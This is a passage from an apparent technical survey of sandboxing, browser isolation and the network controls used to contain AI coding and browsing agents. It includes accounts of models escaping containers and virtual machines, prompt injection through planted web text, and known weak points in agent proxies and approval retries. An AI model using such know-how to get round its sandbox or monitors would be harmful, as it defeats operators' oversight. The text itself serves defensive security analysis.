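Watson and colleagues thought the programming was the largest problem. A developer has to divide a program into parts that communicate by messages, decide which divisions improve security, and check that they do. FreeBSD adopted Capsicum, but Linux and macOS did not. Installing a package also runs code from its developers, few of whom wrote it for capability mode.

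### Choosing a file as permission

A program that can't name files still needs a way to get the files its user wants it to have. Watson and colleagues suggested combining Capsicum with a powerbox, a file dialog that runs with the user's full permissions on behalf of a program that lacks them. When the program requests a file, the dialog shows the user's folders, which the program can't see. The user picks a file, and the dialog gives the program a capability for that file alone. Dragging a file onto a window can work the same way.

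A powerbox adds no extra step for the user, who would have picked the file anyway. A permission prompt for the Documents folder interrupts the user and grants far more access than the task needs. A powerbox also avoids the mistake at Tymshare that Hardy described.

A powerbox suits an agent less well than a word processor. The triage agent may look at dozens of source files for each report, and nobody wants to pick them by hand. The engineer could pick a folder instead, but the agent would then have access to everything in it. A powerbox would work better for the reports themselves. An engineer who drags a report onto the agent shows which report the agent should handle, but not what it should do with the text inside.

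### Putting another kernel in between

Programs in containers share the host's kernel. Two newer designs move much of the work out of that kernel, and *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* places them on a spectrum by how much they move.

Google's gVisor puts an ordinary program, called the Sentry, between untrusted code and the host kernel. gVisor's *Security Model* describes its purpose as extra defence against kernel bugs. Seccomp and Landlock restrict what untrusted code can request from the kernel, but the same large kernel enforces those restrictions, which leaves the code "only one system call away" from compromising the host, according to the introduction to gVisor security. The Sentry handles the untrusted code's system calls itself. It makes some requests of its own to the host kernel but never passes the code's calls through, according to the gVisor documentation.

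Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, studied the performance of the two operations the library would use, opening a file and making a network connection. The Sentry opens files through a separate service called the Gofer, which can supply only the files given to the container. If those don't include the SSH key, the read fails. The Sentry handles network connections with its own software instead of the host's, but the traffic still leaves through the host, so the connection succeeds unless an egress rule stops it.

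The user has to trust the Sentry, the Gofer and the parts of the host kernel that they use. The developers tried to keep the Sentry small on the principle that "there are no bugs in unwritten code". According to gVisor's 2019 account of its design, the Sentry supported 237 system calls. The protection slows programs down. Intercepting a call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a call made directly to Linux, according to a 2021 report on the use of gVisor at the Chinese company Ant. This delay would barely affect a program that mostly calculates, but it would noticeably slow one that opens thousands of small files.

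A virtual machine goes further and gives the untrusted code its own kernel, called the guest kernel. The processor keeps the guest's memory separate with help from the host's hypervisor. A program called a virtual machine monitor emulates the guest's disks, network card and other devices. On Linux the hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of the kernel, and a common monitor is QEMU.

Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for customers. Lambda had previously used containers to separate each customer's programs from one another, and ordinary virtual machines to separate the customers. Firecracker works with KVM and does the job that QEMU usually does, but its "microVMs" leave out almost everything that Lambda's programs don't need. It offers only disks, a network connection, a serial port and a minimal keyboard controller, whereas QEMU can imitate more than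 40 devices. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, and is written in a language that prevents many memory errors.

In a microVM, the library can't find the SSH key because the guest's virtual disk doesn't contain it, and taking over the guest kernel would not change that. Firecracker gives the guest raw block storage instead of access to the host's files, because file systems are large and complex and Amazon did not want to expose the host's. The connection goes out through the virtual network card to the host, and it succeeds here too unless a rule on the host blocks it.

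The user has to trust Firecracker, KVM with its 120,000 lines of code, the host kernel and the processor, but not the guest kernel. Amazon runs each Firecracker process inside a further sandbox in case a guest takes it over. This sandbox has its own file tree and namespaces, and a seccomp filter that permits 24 system calls. Programs that share a processor can sometimes infer each other's data from timing, which makes the processor one of Lampson's covert channels. Agache and colleagues say no single layer can prevent this. Amazon's measures against it include turning off a feature that lets two programs share a processor core.

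Virtual machines used to take seconds to start, which made them impractical for small tasks. Firecracker starts a program in under 125 milliseconds and can create up to 150 microVMs a second on one server. Each microVM needs about 3 megabytes beyond the memory given to the guest, compared with about 13 for Intel's Cloud Hypervisor and 131 for QEMU. Start-up time also depends on the guest kernel, and Ubuntu's standard kernel added 900 milliseconds in the same tests. With start-up this fast and memory overhead this low, a developer can give every agent task a new virtual machine and delete it afterwards.

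### How well the boundaries have held

Agache and colleagues call isolation "stubbornly qualitative", since it is harder to measure than speed or memory. They measured Firecracker's start-up time and memory use, but for security they offered only reasons for confidence. Their best evidence is that Lambda had used Firecracker since 2018 and by 2020 had run code from hundreds of thousands of customers, handling trillions of requests a month. However, they worked for Amazon, and Lambda's smooth record doesn't show how many of those customers tried to break out.

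Bug counts are only a rough guide to how well a sandbox holds. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that just 3% of the Linux kernel's bugs were in frequently used code. This supports blocking rarely used system calls and using virtual machines, whose monitors mostly rely on frequently used kernel code. But the finding measures where researchers found bugs, not how often anyone escaped, and an attacker may need only one of the remaining bugs.

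Long use does not guarantee that a sandbox is safe either. Java's designers intended it to run untrusted programs from the web, and Krzyzanowski describes its sandbox as deceptively simple to build. People were still finding flaws in it after more than twenty years, including some in supporting code that was written in another language and that the sandbox's checks didn't cover.

Some researchers have tried to replace this kind of record with proof. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor*, warn that hypervisors become riskier as they grow, because large programs contain many vulnerabilities. In a companion paper, *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021), they split KVM into a small trusted core and a set of untrusted services, so that proving the core correct is enough to establish security properties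 for the whole hypervisor. Most sandboxes have no such proof. Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, considers the real problem to be that "we can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one".

### Whether a virtual machine is enough

In 2026, capable models reliably escaped containers that had common configuration mistakes, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026). The security firm Trail of Bits reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) that an OpenAI model also escaped an off-the-shelf virtual machine, both before and after a researcher updated the virtual machine's software.

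Trail of Bits concluded that developers can no longer assume an ordinary virtual machine will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed, introducing the firm's findings in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) with the words "It won't work". Some of his readers objected that this was the wrong test. One replied that virtual machines "are not and never were sandboxes" and that people misuse them as such. Another doubted that the model would have had much success without access to outside security research.

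The test conditions favoured the model. The model was a preview of a version specialised for security work, and the researcher told it to break out and let it work for hours. He also started it outside the virtual machine, with a login to get inside, because he expected escape attempts to crash the machine. An agent that starts inside a sandbox would know less about the host. The computer ran an older release of Linux, and the researcher blamed slow updates for part of the result.

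These conditions make the result a poor estimate of how often an ordinary coding agent would escape. But a standard virtual machine still can't be assumed safe, because the model also used previously unknown flaws to escape after the researcher had rebuilt QEMU and the networking library from the latest source code. A defender facing a determined attacker can't assume that the attacker will lack time or information.

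The same model failed to escape from Firecracker, but it crashed the host through Linux kernel flaws that developers had already fixed in newer versions. Trail of Bits thought it might have escaped with more time. This is one model on one person's computer, but the result fits the reasoning behind Firecracker, which is that a monitor with fewer features gives an attacker less to work with. It is worth asking which virtual machine a product uses, and how quickly its operators install updates, before relying on it.

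*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) argues that a rogue model might study the hypervisor or the underlying hardware to subvert them later, and that containing such a model requires fundamentally new isolation mechanisms. The argument concerns models that could threaten humanity, for which even a small chance of escape would be too great.

Other parts of the system may be weaker than the virtual machine. In a forum post, *deepy's shortform*, deepy argues that getting through both gVisor and a hypervisor is much harder than finding a bug in a proxy service that the sandbox is allowed to use. Green (2026) recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI's agents reached the open internet in 2026 through flaws in the package proxy that was their only permitted way out. This supports deepy's argument, and a stronger hypervisor would not have made the proxy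 any more secure.

### Requests that the boundary permits

Removing a virtual machine's network card closes every route to the outside except those the developer adds back. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that runs each agent task in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The agent can reach the outside only through a few channels controlled by a program on the host, and the host refuses any connection unless an allowlist or a person has approved it. In this system, the malicious library would not get the SSH key or a connection to the outsider's server.

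The library could still put private code in a comment on the code host, if the agent has permission to post there. Ghosh says the system "decides who the agent may talk to, not what it says". He also warns that a permitted server may pass data on to destinations that aren't on the approved list.

Watson and colleagues found a small version of this problem in dhclient. Even in capability mode, the program could write any message to the system log and make any change to its record of network addresses, because it legitimately held descriptors for both. They suggested having it send its entries to another part of the program that would accept only correctly formatted ones. That could work for a network address, which has a fixed form, but not for the triage agent's free-text comments.

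## Sandboxes in web browsers

A web browser runs strangers' code on almost every page it opens. It also stores the cookies that keep its user logged in to their bank, email and employer. A cookie is a piece of data that a website gives the browser, and the browser sends it back with later requests to that site. Browser makers could not protect login cookies by cutting pages off from the network, because most pages need to contact their own site to work. Their experience is the closest precedent for sandboxing an agent that holds valid logins.

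### The same-origin policy

Browsers separate pages by origin, which *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines as a combination of scheme, host and port. Two encrypted pages at example.com normally have the same origin. A page at www.example.com has a different one, and so does an unencrypted page at example.com. A script can read and change anything in its own origin but generally can't read anything from another, so a script on a recipe site can't read the webmail open in the next tab.

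The policy is much looser about sending. A page may send requests to any origin, and may display images and run scripts from any origin. Barth points out that people couldn't follow links if browsers blocked requests between origins. The web's default is close to the opposite of an agent's egress allowlist.

A script that a page loads from another server runs with the page's full authority. So does a script that an attacker inserts into the page, an attack called cross-site scripting. On a medical site, either script can read the patient's records. Barth calls this ambient authority, because the browser grants permission based on the page's address, regardless of what the script was supposed to do. Cross-site scripting is the web's closest equivalent to prompt injection, because in both, a stranger's text acts as instructions with someone else's permissions.

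Origins can also be too coarse. In Barth's example, a university puts every student's web page on one host, so the pages all share an origin and can interfere with each other.

### Renderers and the browser process

The same-origin policy is only as reliable as the code that enforces it. In the late 2000s, many browsers moved the code that interprets pages into separate processes called renderers. A renderer runs in an operating-system sandbox. When it needs something from outside the sandbox, it sends a request to the browser process, which has wider permissions and acts as a broker.

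This design protected the user's computer much better than it protected their accounts. One renderer could hold pages from several sites, and a malicious page could cause this by embedding another site in a frame. An attacker who took over the renderer could then read the other site's data without leaving the sandbox.

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google changed Chrome so that each renderer handles pages from only one site. The design is meant to guard against two kinds of attacker. The first exploits a bug to run any code in the renderer, and can then lie to the browser process about which site it represents. The second can read all of the renderer's memory, including data that the same-origin policy should protect, but can't lie to the browser process.

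Attacks such as Spectre, disclosed in 2018, made it urgent for browsers to protect data in memory from scripts. Processors save time by carrying out some instructions before it is clear whether they are needed, which slightly changes how long later operations take. A script can use these timing differences to work out the contents of memory it has no permission to read, even if the browser has no bugs.

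Browser makers first tried to make these traces harder to read by giving scripts less precise clocks. Reis and colleagues considered this ineffective, because scripts can build clocks in many other ways and can amplify the timing differences. Changes to the script compiler slowed some scripts by up to 15% and still missed variants of the attack. Site Isolation instead keeps other sites' data out of a script's process, on the assumption that the script may read everything there. Mozilla reached the same conclusion for Firefox. The Hacker News (2021) quotes Mozilla engineer Anny Gakhokidze as saying that separate processes were the only way to protect memory against such attacks.

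Separating the pages was not enough, because pages are allowed to load images and scripts from other sites. A malicious page could request a private document as if it were an image. The image would fail to display, but the document would already be in the renderer's memory. Chrome therefore checks responses before they reach the renderer and withholds web pages and common data formats from other sites. Many servers mislabel their files, so Chrome also inspects the beginning of each file. Trusting the labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses, whereas the combined check blocks less than 1%.

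The browser process also keeps its own record of which site each renderer may handle. If a renderer requests another site's cookies or saved passwords, the browser process can refuse and shut the renderer down, because an uncompromised renderer would never make such a request. Login cookies that a site has marked as inaccessible to scripts never enter the renderer. The browser process adds them to outgoing requests, much as a credential broker does for an agent.

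The change took five years and about 450,000 lines of new or altered code. Reis and colleagues measured its cost in October 2018 by comparing equal groups of Chrome users on Windows with and without it:

| Measure | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median user | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Total memory, median user | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
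| The same, for the back and forward buttons | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Site isolation raised Chrome's overall memory use by 9% to 13%. Google accepted this increase on desktop computers but was more cautious on phones. Chrome for Android isolates only the sites that users log in to, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*.

The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that would have let one site read another's pages, and the new design blocks such bugs in principle, apart from its known gaps. Researchers reported nine in the six months before the launch and two in the six months after. The numbers are small and come from the team that built the defence, and bug hunters may have moved on to other targets. One gap is that images and video from other sites still enter the renderer. Another is that Chrome isolates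 whole sites, so mail.example.com and blog.example.com can share a process. Barth had advised against using sites as the boundary, but up to 13.4% of page loads relied on a feature that stricter separation would have broken.

### A valid cookie on someone else's request

Suppose a user is logged in to a bank and then opens a malicious page in another tab. A script on the page submits a hidden transfer form to the bank. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, as browsers traditionally did for every request to the bank. The bank sees a valid login and makes the transfer.

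Cross-site request forgery is one of Rajani and colleagues' examples of a confused deputy. *Defeating Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks with Browser-Enforced Authenticity Protection* describes the browser as the user's deputy. The browser holds the cookie, much as Hardy's compiler held its licence, and the malicious page supplies only the destination.

In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the browser send a request to the user's bank with the user's cookie attached. Site Isolation doesn't prevent this, because the same-origin policy permits the request and the page doesn't need to see the cookie or read the bank's reply. Any credential broker that checks only the destination has the same weakness. It will add the right credential to a request for the right host even if the user didn't make the request.

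*Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) reports that Gmail had a flaw of this kind in late 2007. It says an attacker used the flaw to add a filter that forwarded all of a man's mail, but notes that the man later repudiated the story.

They also describe a reversed form of the attack, in which a malicious page logs the user in to an honest site under the attacker's account. If the user then searches the web or enters a credit card number, the attacker can later find the searches or the number in his own account, even though no data has gone to a suspicious host. A similar gap later turned up in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, where data could be sent to an approved host under an outsider's account.

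The most popular remedy is an anti-forgery token. The site puts an unguessable value in each of its forms and rejects any request without it. A malicious page can submit a form to the bank, but the same-origin policy stops it from reading the bank's page to learn the token. The cookie identifies the user, but the bank needs the token as evidence that the request began on its own page.

Tokens work well when developers implement them correctly, but Barth and colleagues found that many had not. Some sites leaked the token to other sites, and many left the login form unprotected because a user who hasn't logged in has no session to attach a token to. A token is also a string, so it has the drawback that Miller and colleagues described for copyable permissions. If the site reuses the user's session identifier as the token, anyone who receives a saved copy of the page can impersonate the user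 until the session ends.

The browser can also send the site information about where a request came from. The Referer header already contained the address of the previous page, but some networks and browsers removed it for privacy. Barth and colleagues measured how often this happened by placing advertisements that 283,945 browsers displayed. The header was often missing from unencrypted requests but rarely from encrypted ones, so a site that used encryption could require it and still serve 99.9% of the users they observed. They proposed a new header, Origin, that would contain only the scheme, host and port, and Barth's 2011 standard defines it.

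### SameSite cookies

All these defences require work from each site's developers. An early proposal by West, a Google engineer, put the check in the browser instead. A site can mark a cookie as "same-site", and the browser then leaves it off requests that other sites trigger. The forged request still reaches the bank, but without the login cookie.

W3C's *Standardizing Security Semantics of Cross-Site Cookies*, a working draft, compares the settings now in use. "Strict" withholds the cookie from every request that another site caused. This is very safe, but a user who follows a link from their email to a shop appears logged out, and few sites use it. "Lax" sends the cookie when the user follows an ordinary link, but withholds it from embedded content and from forms that change something on the server. This protection relies on sites not making changes in response to ordinary links, but Barth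 and colleagues had noted that some sites do. "None" removes the protection. Some services need this setting, including card payments that pass the customer from a shop to their bank and back.

Chrome applies a slightly weakened version of Lax to cookies that specify no setting. In July 2025, HTTP Archive, a project that regularly crawls popular websites, found that 63% of the cookies that sites set for themselves specified no setting, while 3% specified Strict, 19% Lax and 11% None. For most cookies, any protection of this kind therefore depends on which browser the visitor uses. The revised cookie specification, *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), was still a draft in November 2026.

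### Content Security Policy

SameSite cookies offer no protection if an attacker gets a script into the bank's own page, because that script's requests come from the bank's site. Content Security Policy (CSP) is meant to limit the damage from such an attack. The site sends a policy with each page, and the browser enforces it. The policy is an allowlist that can specify which hosts the page may load scripts, images and other files from, and which hosts it may send forms and other data to.

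Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, tested how well these lists worked. They extracted every policy from a Google search index of about 106 billion pages on a billion hosts. About 1.7 million hosts had a policy, but many used identical ones from the same shopping software, which left 26,011 distinct policies. They then checked automatically whether each would stop a script that an attacker had inserted.

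About 95% of the policies that tried to restrict scripts (94.68%) failed to do so, and 99.34% of hosts with a policy got no protection from it against cross-site scripting. Most of these policies failed because they used a setting called "unsafe-inline", which lets the browser run any script written directly into the page, including an attacker's. Almost 88% had this setting, often because the developers' own pages contained many such scripts.

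The stricter policies are more relevant to agents. Weichselbaum and colleagues excluded every policy with an obvious hole of this kind and could still bypass 51% of the remaining 2,437, usually because of a host on the approved list. CSP relies on approved hosts to serve only safe scripts, but many large hosts will return a script that the requester can partly control, or offer a widely used library that runs text on the page as code. Of the 15 hosts that developers most often approved, 14 had at least one of these problems.

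None of these features was a security flaw in itself, so the hosts' owners had no reason to remove them. They became dangerous only when another site put the host on its list. Longer lists were much more likely to fail. The median policy approved 12 hosts, and 94.8% of policies of that length failed. Removing the unsafe features from the ten worst hosts would hardly have helped, because 66% of all policies would still have failed due to the remaining hosts.

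Developers could narrow an entry to one folder on a host, but this didn't work reliably either. Many sites have pages that redirect visitors elsewhere, and browsers stopped checking the folder after a redirect, to avoid revealing private information about where it led. *Complex Security Policy*, by Roth, Barron and colleagues, studied the policies of 10,000 prominent domains over time and also found that some lists included expired or mistyped domains, which an attacker could register.

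These figures count policies that would fail if an attacker found a way to insert a script, and many of the sites may have had no such weakness. Weichselbaum and colleagues were also promoting a replacement. But their automated search looked for only a few kinds of unsafe feature, so they think the true failure rate was higher. An agent's egress allowlist could fail in a similar way. The triage agent's list has only three hosts, and the study found very short lists fairly safe, but a code host offers far more functions than the developer had in mind when approving it.

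### Nonces and hashes

The replacement approves scripts individually, so it no longer matters what else a script's host might serve. One way to do this is with a nonce, a new random value that the site generates each time it sends a page. The site puts the nonce in the policy and on each of its own scripts, and the browser runs only scripts with a matching value. An attacker who inserts a script can't predict the nonce. For a script that never changes, the site can instead put a hash in the policy, which serves as a fingerprint of the script's exact text.

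Many scripts load further scripts, which would lack the nonce. Weichselbaum and colleagues therefore proposed "strict-dynamic", a setting that tells the browser to also trust scripts loaded by a trusted script. This makes nonces far easier to adopt but extends trust to code the developer may never have seen. Chromium's *Web Mitigation Metrics* tracks policies that use nonces or hashes as its baseline, and those that also avoid strict-dynamic as a higher standard.

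Sites have been slow to adopt CSP. HTTP Archive's *Security* found a CSP on 21.9% of sites in 2025, up from 18.5% a year earlier, but most used it for purposes other than restricting scripts, such as requiring encryption. Among policies that restricted scripts, about 20% used nonces, 10% used strict-dynamic and 92% contained unsafe-inline. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* found a policy on about 21% of the 819,002 popular sites in its June 2026 crawl. Of those policies, 24.7% used nonces, 1.6% used strict-dynamic and 46.8% contained unsafe-inline.

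The two surveys differ partly because Report URI counted all policies, including those that don't restrict scripts. Neither survey's unsafe-inline figure measures how many sites are exposed, because current browsers ignore unsafe-inline when the policy also has a nonce. Report URI sells tools for monitoring these policies, so it benefits from bad news about them. Its main conclusion is still plausible and fits the cookie figures: protections that a browser or hosting company can switch on for everyone have spread, while those that each site must configure have lagged. Large services with security teams are an exception, and Report URI lists Dropbox, Cloudflare and Discord among those that use nonces.

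### Agents that drive a logged-in browser

All these protections assume that different sites' code stays separate, with the user as the only link between them. An agent that operates the user's browser is another link. People use such agents to work across sites, for example to read a recipe on one and fill a shopping basket on another. Parker (2025), writing for Chrome's security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says that a compromised agent with no restrictions would be "effectively a Site Isolation bypass".

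Suppose a review on the recipe site contains planted instructions and the agent follows them to the user's webmail. The protections between the sites remain in force but have little to act on:

| Protection | What it does to a malicious page | What it does to a misled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer sandbox | Keeps the page's code away from the user's files | Still confines the page's code, but not the agent |
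| Site Isolation | Keeps the webmail out of the page's process | Doesn't stop the agent from opening the webmail and reading it |
| Anti-forgery token | Rejects the page's forged request | Accepts the request, because the agent uses the webmail's own form |
| SameSite cookie | Leaves the login off the page's request | Includes the login, because the request starts on the webmail site |
| Content Security Policy | Blocks a script inserted into the page | Has no effect on planted text, which needs no script |

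The anti-forgery defences fail here because they check which site a request came from. The agent clicks the same buttons the user would, so its request comes from the correct site and the webmail provider has no obvious way to distinguish it from one the user made.

Google's main structural defense is what Parker calls Agent Origin Sets. For each task, a gating function selects the relevant origins and sorts them into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. Chrome can withhold everything else from the model, including an advertisement from an unrelated origin on a relevant page. The gating function must approve any new origin before the agent visits it. When the model generates a URL itself, Chrome allows only known public URLs, because an invented one could contain private data.

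In the example above, the set of origins for the recipe task should include the recipe site and the shop but not the webmail, so the agent can't read or send mail. This restores some of the old separation, but only for the length of the task. Data can still move from any origin the agent may read to any origin where it may act. If the user asks the agent to order whatever a friend's email recommends, the set has to include both the webmail and the shop.

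The boundary also depends on a model's judgement. Chrome can enforce the sets strictly once they exist, but a variant of what Parker calls the User Alignment Critic decides whether a new origin is relevant. The critic is a separate model that also reviews each action the agent proposes. It receives a description of the action and none of the web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly, but it also has less information to work with. It could easily reject a visit to the user's bank during a recipe search, but it may have trouble catching an order for the wrong product from the right shop.

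Other layers resemble older browser features. The agent has no direct access to stored passwords and must ask the user before Chrome uses one to sign in to a site. It also asks before visiting banking or medical sites, which Chrome identifies from a fixed list, and it is supposed to pause before making a purchase or sending a message. A classifier checks each page for planted instructions, though Parker says it can't catch everything.

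Parker's post describes a design but gives no attack success rates. Chrome's first version was simpler than that design and tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act. Google says it tests the agent continuously against hostile sites and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for reporting breaches of these boundaries. Their reports could provide better evidence over time, as bug reports did for Site Isolation.

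Even perfect separation by origin would do little for the triage agent, because the code host holds the customers' reports, the private code and the public repository, and may well serve them all from a single origin. Barth's university has the same problem, since people there who have no reason to trust each other share one address.

### Why an agent is harder to label than a page

Experience with web browsers supports keeping an agent's credentials in a separate process and approving particular requests instead of whole hosts. Both measures worked on the web with tolerable drawbacks, partly because a browser can identify where each piece of code came from before running it. A page can load more scripts later, but its developers largely determine what those scripts do, and the browser can attach the page's origin to every request they make.

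An agent's next action depends on what it has just read. Given the same request, the same model may buy flour after reading one review and open the user's webmail after reading another. A nonce lets a browser run a site's own scripts and ignore an attacker's, but it can't solve this problem because an agent has to read strangers' text to do its job, and that text can influence its decisions without looking like an instruction.

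Barth's standard allows a browser to list in the Origin header every origin that contributed to a request. An accurate label for an agent's request might look similar: an agent that had read a recipe, six reviews and an email would have to list every source on its order to the shop. The shop could refuse any order that listed an unfamiliar source, which would block most of what people want agents for, or it could accept every order and learn nothing from the label. The same choice arose with Rajani and colleagues' full tracking of influence.

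Some early browsers tried to track where data had been and stop it from leaving. Barth reports that these approaches "proved difficult to implement at the time", and the same-origin policy prevailed. Agent designers are now returning to them. Parker says CaMeL, which tracks the sources of an agent's data, partly inspired Chrome's critic.

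## How agent products build sandboxes and network rules

Developers of agent products have mostly built on the isolation that operating systems already provide. They decide how much of the agent to put inside the sandbox, which of the user's files to include, and who can allow exceptions to the sandbox's restrictions.

### Anthropic's three products

Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox for each of its three main agent products, partly because their users differ in how well they can judge an agent's actions. Claude.ai is a chat assistant that also runs code. Claude Code is for software developers, and Claude Cowork does general office work on a user's desktop. In the table, "agent loop" means the runtime, which is the program around the model.

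| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Operating-system sandbox around shell commands | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Agent loop | On Anthropic's servers | On the user's computer, outside the sandbox | At first inside the virtual machine, now outside it |
| Files within reach | Temporary files that last for one session | Can read almost the whole computer and write to the project folder | Folders the user selects, plus a settings folder |
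| Credentials | Those on the user's computer are out of reach | On the same computer, and readable unless the user blocks them | In the computer's keychain, with a limited token for each session in the virtual machine |
| Exceptions | The user has none to approve | The user, a saved rule or a reviewing model can grant them | The user picks folders and connectors, and administrators can restrict the folders |

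Claude.ai runs code entirely on Anthropic's servers, so the code can't touch files on the user's computer. Anthropic mainly has to protect its infrastructure and keep customers separate. But the agent has no lasting workspace and can't work on anything the user hasn't given it.

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change, shell command and network connection. Within weeks, users were approving requests with little attention, so Anthropic added a sandbox where most commands could run without approval. The agent loop runs outside the sandbox and decides for each command whether to enforce it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. According to Anthropic, the settings determine whether the user approves the retry, a separate model reviews it, or it runs without any check. A saved rule that allows a command also approves its retry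 outside the sandbox. Organisations can switch retries off, and those that rely on the sandbox for security probably should, since otherwise one careless approval can let a command run outside it.

Cowork's typical user can't be expected to judge a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on approvals. In the first version, the whole agent loop ran inside a virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic moved the loop outside so that the agent could still respond and help fix the problem. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limits which files and network the agent's code can reach.

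A misled agent can still damage whatever is in the folders the user shares with Cowork. Users can reduce this risk by sharing a folder as read-only, or by allowing changes but not deletions.

A shared folder is also a way out of the sandbox, because other programs may later run files that the agent wrote there. Claude Code therefore blocks sandboxed commands from changing Claude Code's settings or the shell startup files and git hooks in the project folder. Tracekit Box, Ghosh's Firecracker-based system, gives the agent a copy of the project without credential files. The agent's changes come back as a patch, and a program outside the virtual machine decides whether to accept each changed file before any of them reaches the real project. Changes to files that control automation need explicit consent. These rules make it harder to plant a script that runs later, but they can't detect a subtly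 wrong bug fix.

### Codex and OpenShell

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, resembles Claude Code when it runs on a user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system confines the commands Codex runs. By default, these commands can write only to the project folder and have no network access.

The cloud version of Codex works in two phases. During setup, scripts install the project's packages and have access to the internet and any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets and starts the agent, with internet access off unless the user has enabled it. This design would suit part of the bug-triage agent's work, since the packages could be installed before the agent read a customer's report. It would not let the agent post comments, which requires a network connection and a credential. The firm would also have to trust the packages, because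 their code can run while the secrets are present.

When Codex needs an exception, it asks the user by default. A user can instead send requests to a reviewing agent, which looks for destructive actions, signs of exfiltration and attempts to find credentials. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. OpenAI (2026) uses this reviewer for its own staff, along with central rules that employees can't override. These rules allow expected domains, block some others and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

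Default settings can matter as much as the design. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and if a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that on macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen policy. But if a user turns on network access in Codex without setting domain rules, its commands get unrestricted network access.

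NVIDIA's OpenShell puts the entire agent inside the sandbox. According to *How OpenShell Works*, a program called the supervisor runs in each sandbox, starts the agent with restricted permissions and enforces rules that come from a separate gateway. OpenShell combines Landlock's file restrictions, a system call filter, a network namespace and an egress proxy.

OpenShell's network rules can also specify which programs may contact a destination. In an example from NVIDIA's *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies*, only listed programs, such as Python and the download tool curl, can contact a local model server. This rule would do little against a malicious Python library, because the library runs as part of Python, which is on the list.

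### One request through an egress proxy

If the triage agent needs to install a package, its installer has to contact the package registry, which is one of the three destinations on the firm's allowlist.

In Claude Code, the installer has no direct route to the internet. On Linux it runs in a separate network namespace, and on macOS the sandbox blocks all connections except those to the proxy. Environment variables give the installer the proxy's address. Programs that don't use these variables, including most database drivers, can't connect even to an approved host. This is inconvenient, but it stops programs from bypassing the rules by connecting directly.

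The installer gives the proxy the registry's hostname, and the proxy checks it against the lists of allowed and blocked domains. Claude Code's allowlist starts empty. If the host isn't listed, the user may get a prompt, or the proxy may refuse the request because an administrator set it to. Tracekit Box holds such a request for up to two minutes while a person decides, and no program in the virtual machine can approve it. Tracekit Box also sends every request it might allow to a separate program, called the signer, which applies its own policy and keeps a signed record.

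Once the name passes, the proxy must find the registry's IP address. Looking up a name can leak data, because the agent chose the name and the request may reach servers run by the domain's owner. Tracekit Box therefore gives the virtual machine no way to look up names. The host looks them up instead, and it looks up an unlisted name only after both the signer and a person have approved the connection.

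The proxy must also check the address that an approved name resolves to, since it could be the user's own computer or a service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. Claude Code refuses these addresses but allows approved names on a company's private network. Codex also refuses private network addresses unless the user changes a setting. OpenAI calls its check "best-effort" because the name could resolve to a different address by the time the connection opens. Tracekit Box prevents this by connecting to the exact address it checked.

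The installer and the registry then set up an encrypted connection through the proxy. A proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can see the host, the port and usually a server name at the start of the connection, but not which package the installer requests or what it sends. Claude Code's proxy relies on the hostname the program supplied, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach unlisted hosts. Tracekit Box checks the destination more strictly. It requires the server name in the opening message to match the requested host and refuses connections that hide that name, but it can't see the content either.

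To read an encrypted request, the proxy must present its own certificate to the installer, decrypt the request, apply its rules and encrypt the request again for the registry. The sandbox must be set up to trust the proxy's certificate, and programs that accept only a particular certificate will stop working. By default, Tracekit Box decrypts only connections to hosts for which it holds a secret.

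Decrypting traffic makes more detailed rules possible, but someone still has to write them. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic so the proxy can add credentials, but the setting doesn't filter the content. In the cloud version of Codex, a user can limit the agent to types of request intended for reading, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. This would prevent many changes on the server, but the agent still writes the address in each read request and could include private data in it.

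More useful rules have to be written for a particular service. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that handles git, the version control system, for the web version of Claude Code. Before adding the real login, the proxy checks that the agent is sending code only to the permitted branch. A similar proxy could limit the triage agent to the report it was handling, but couldn't check whether the agent's label or comment was honest.

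### Services whose addresses change

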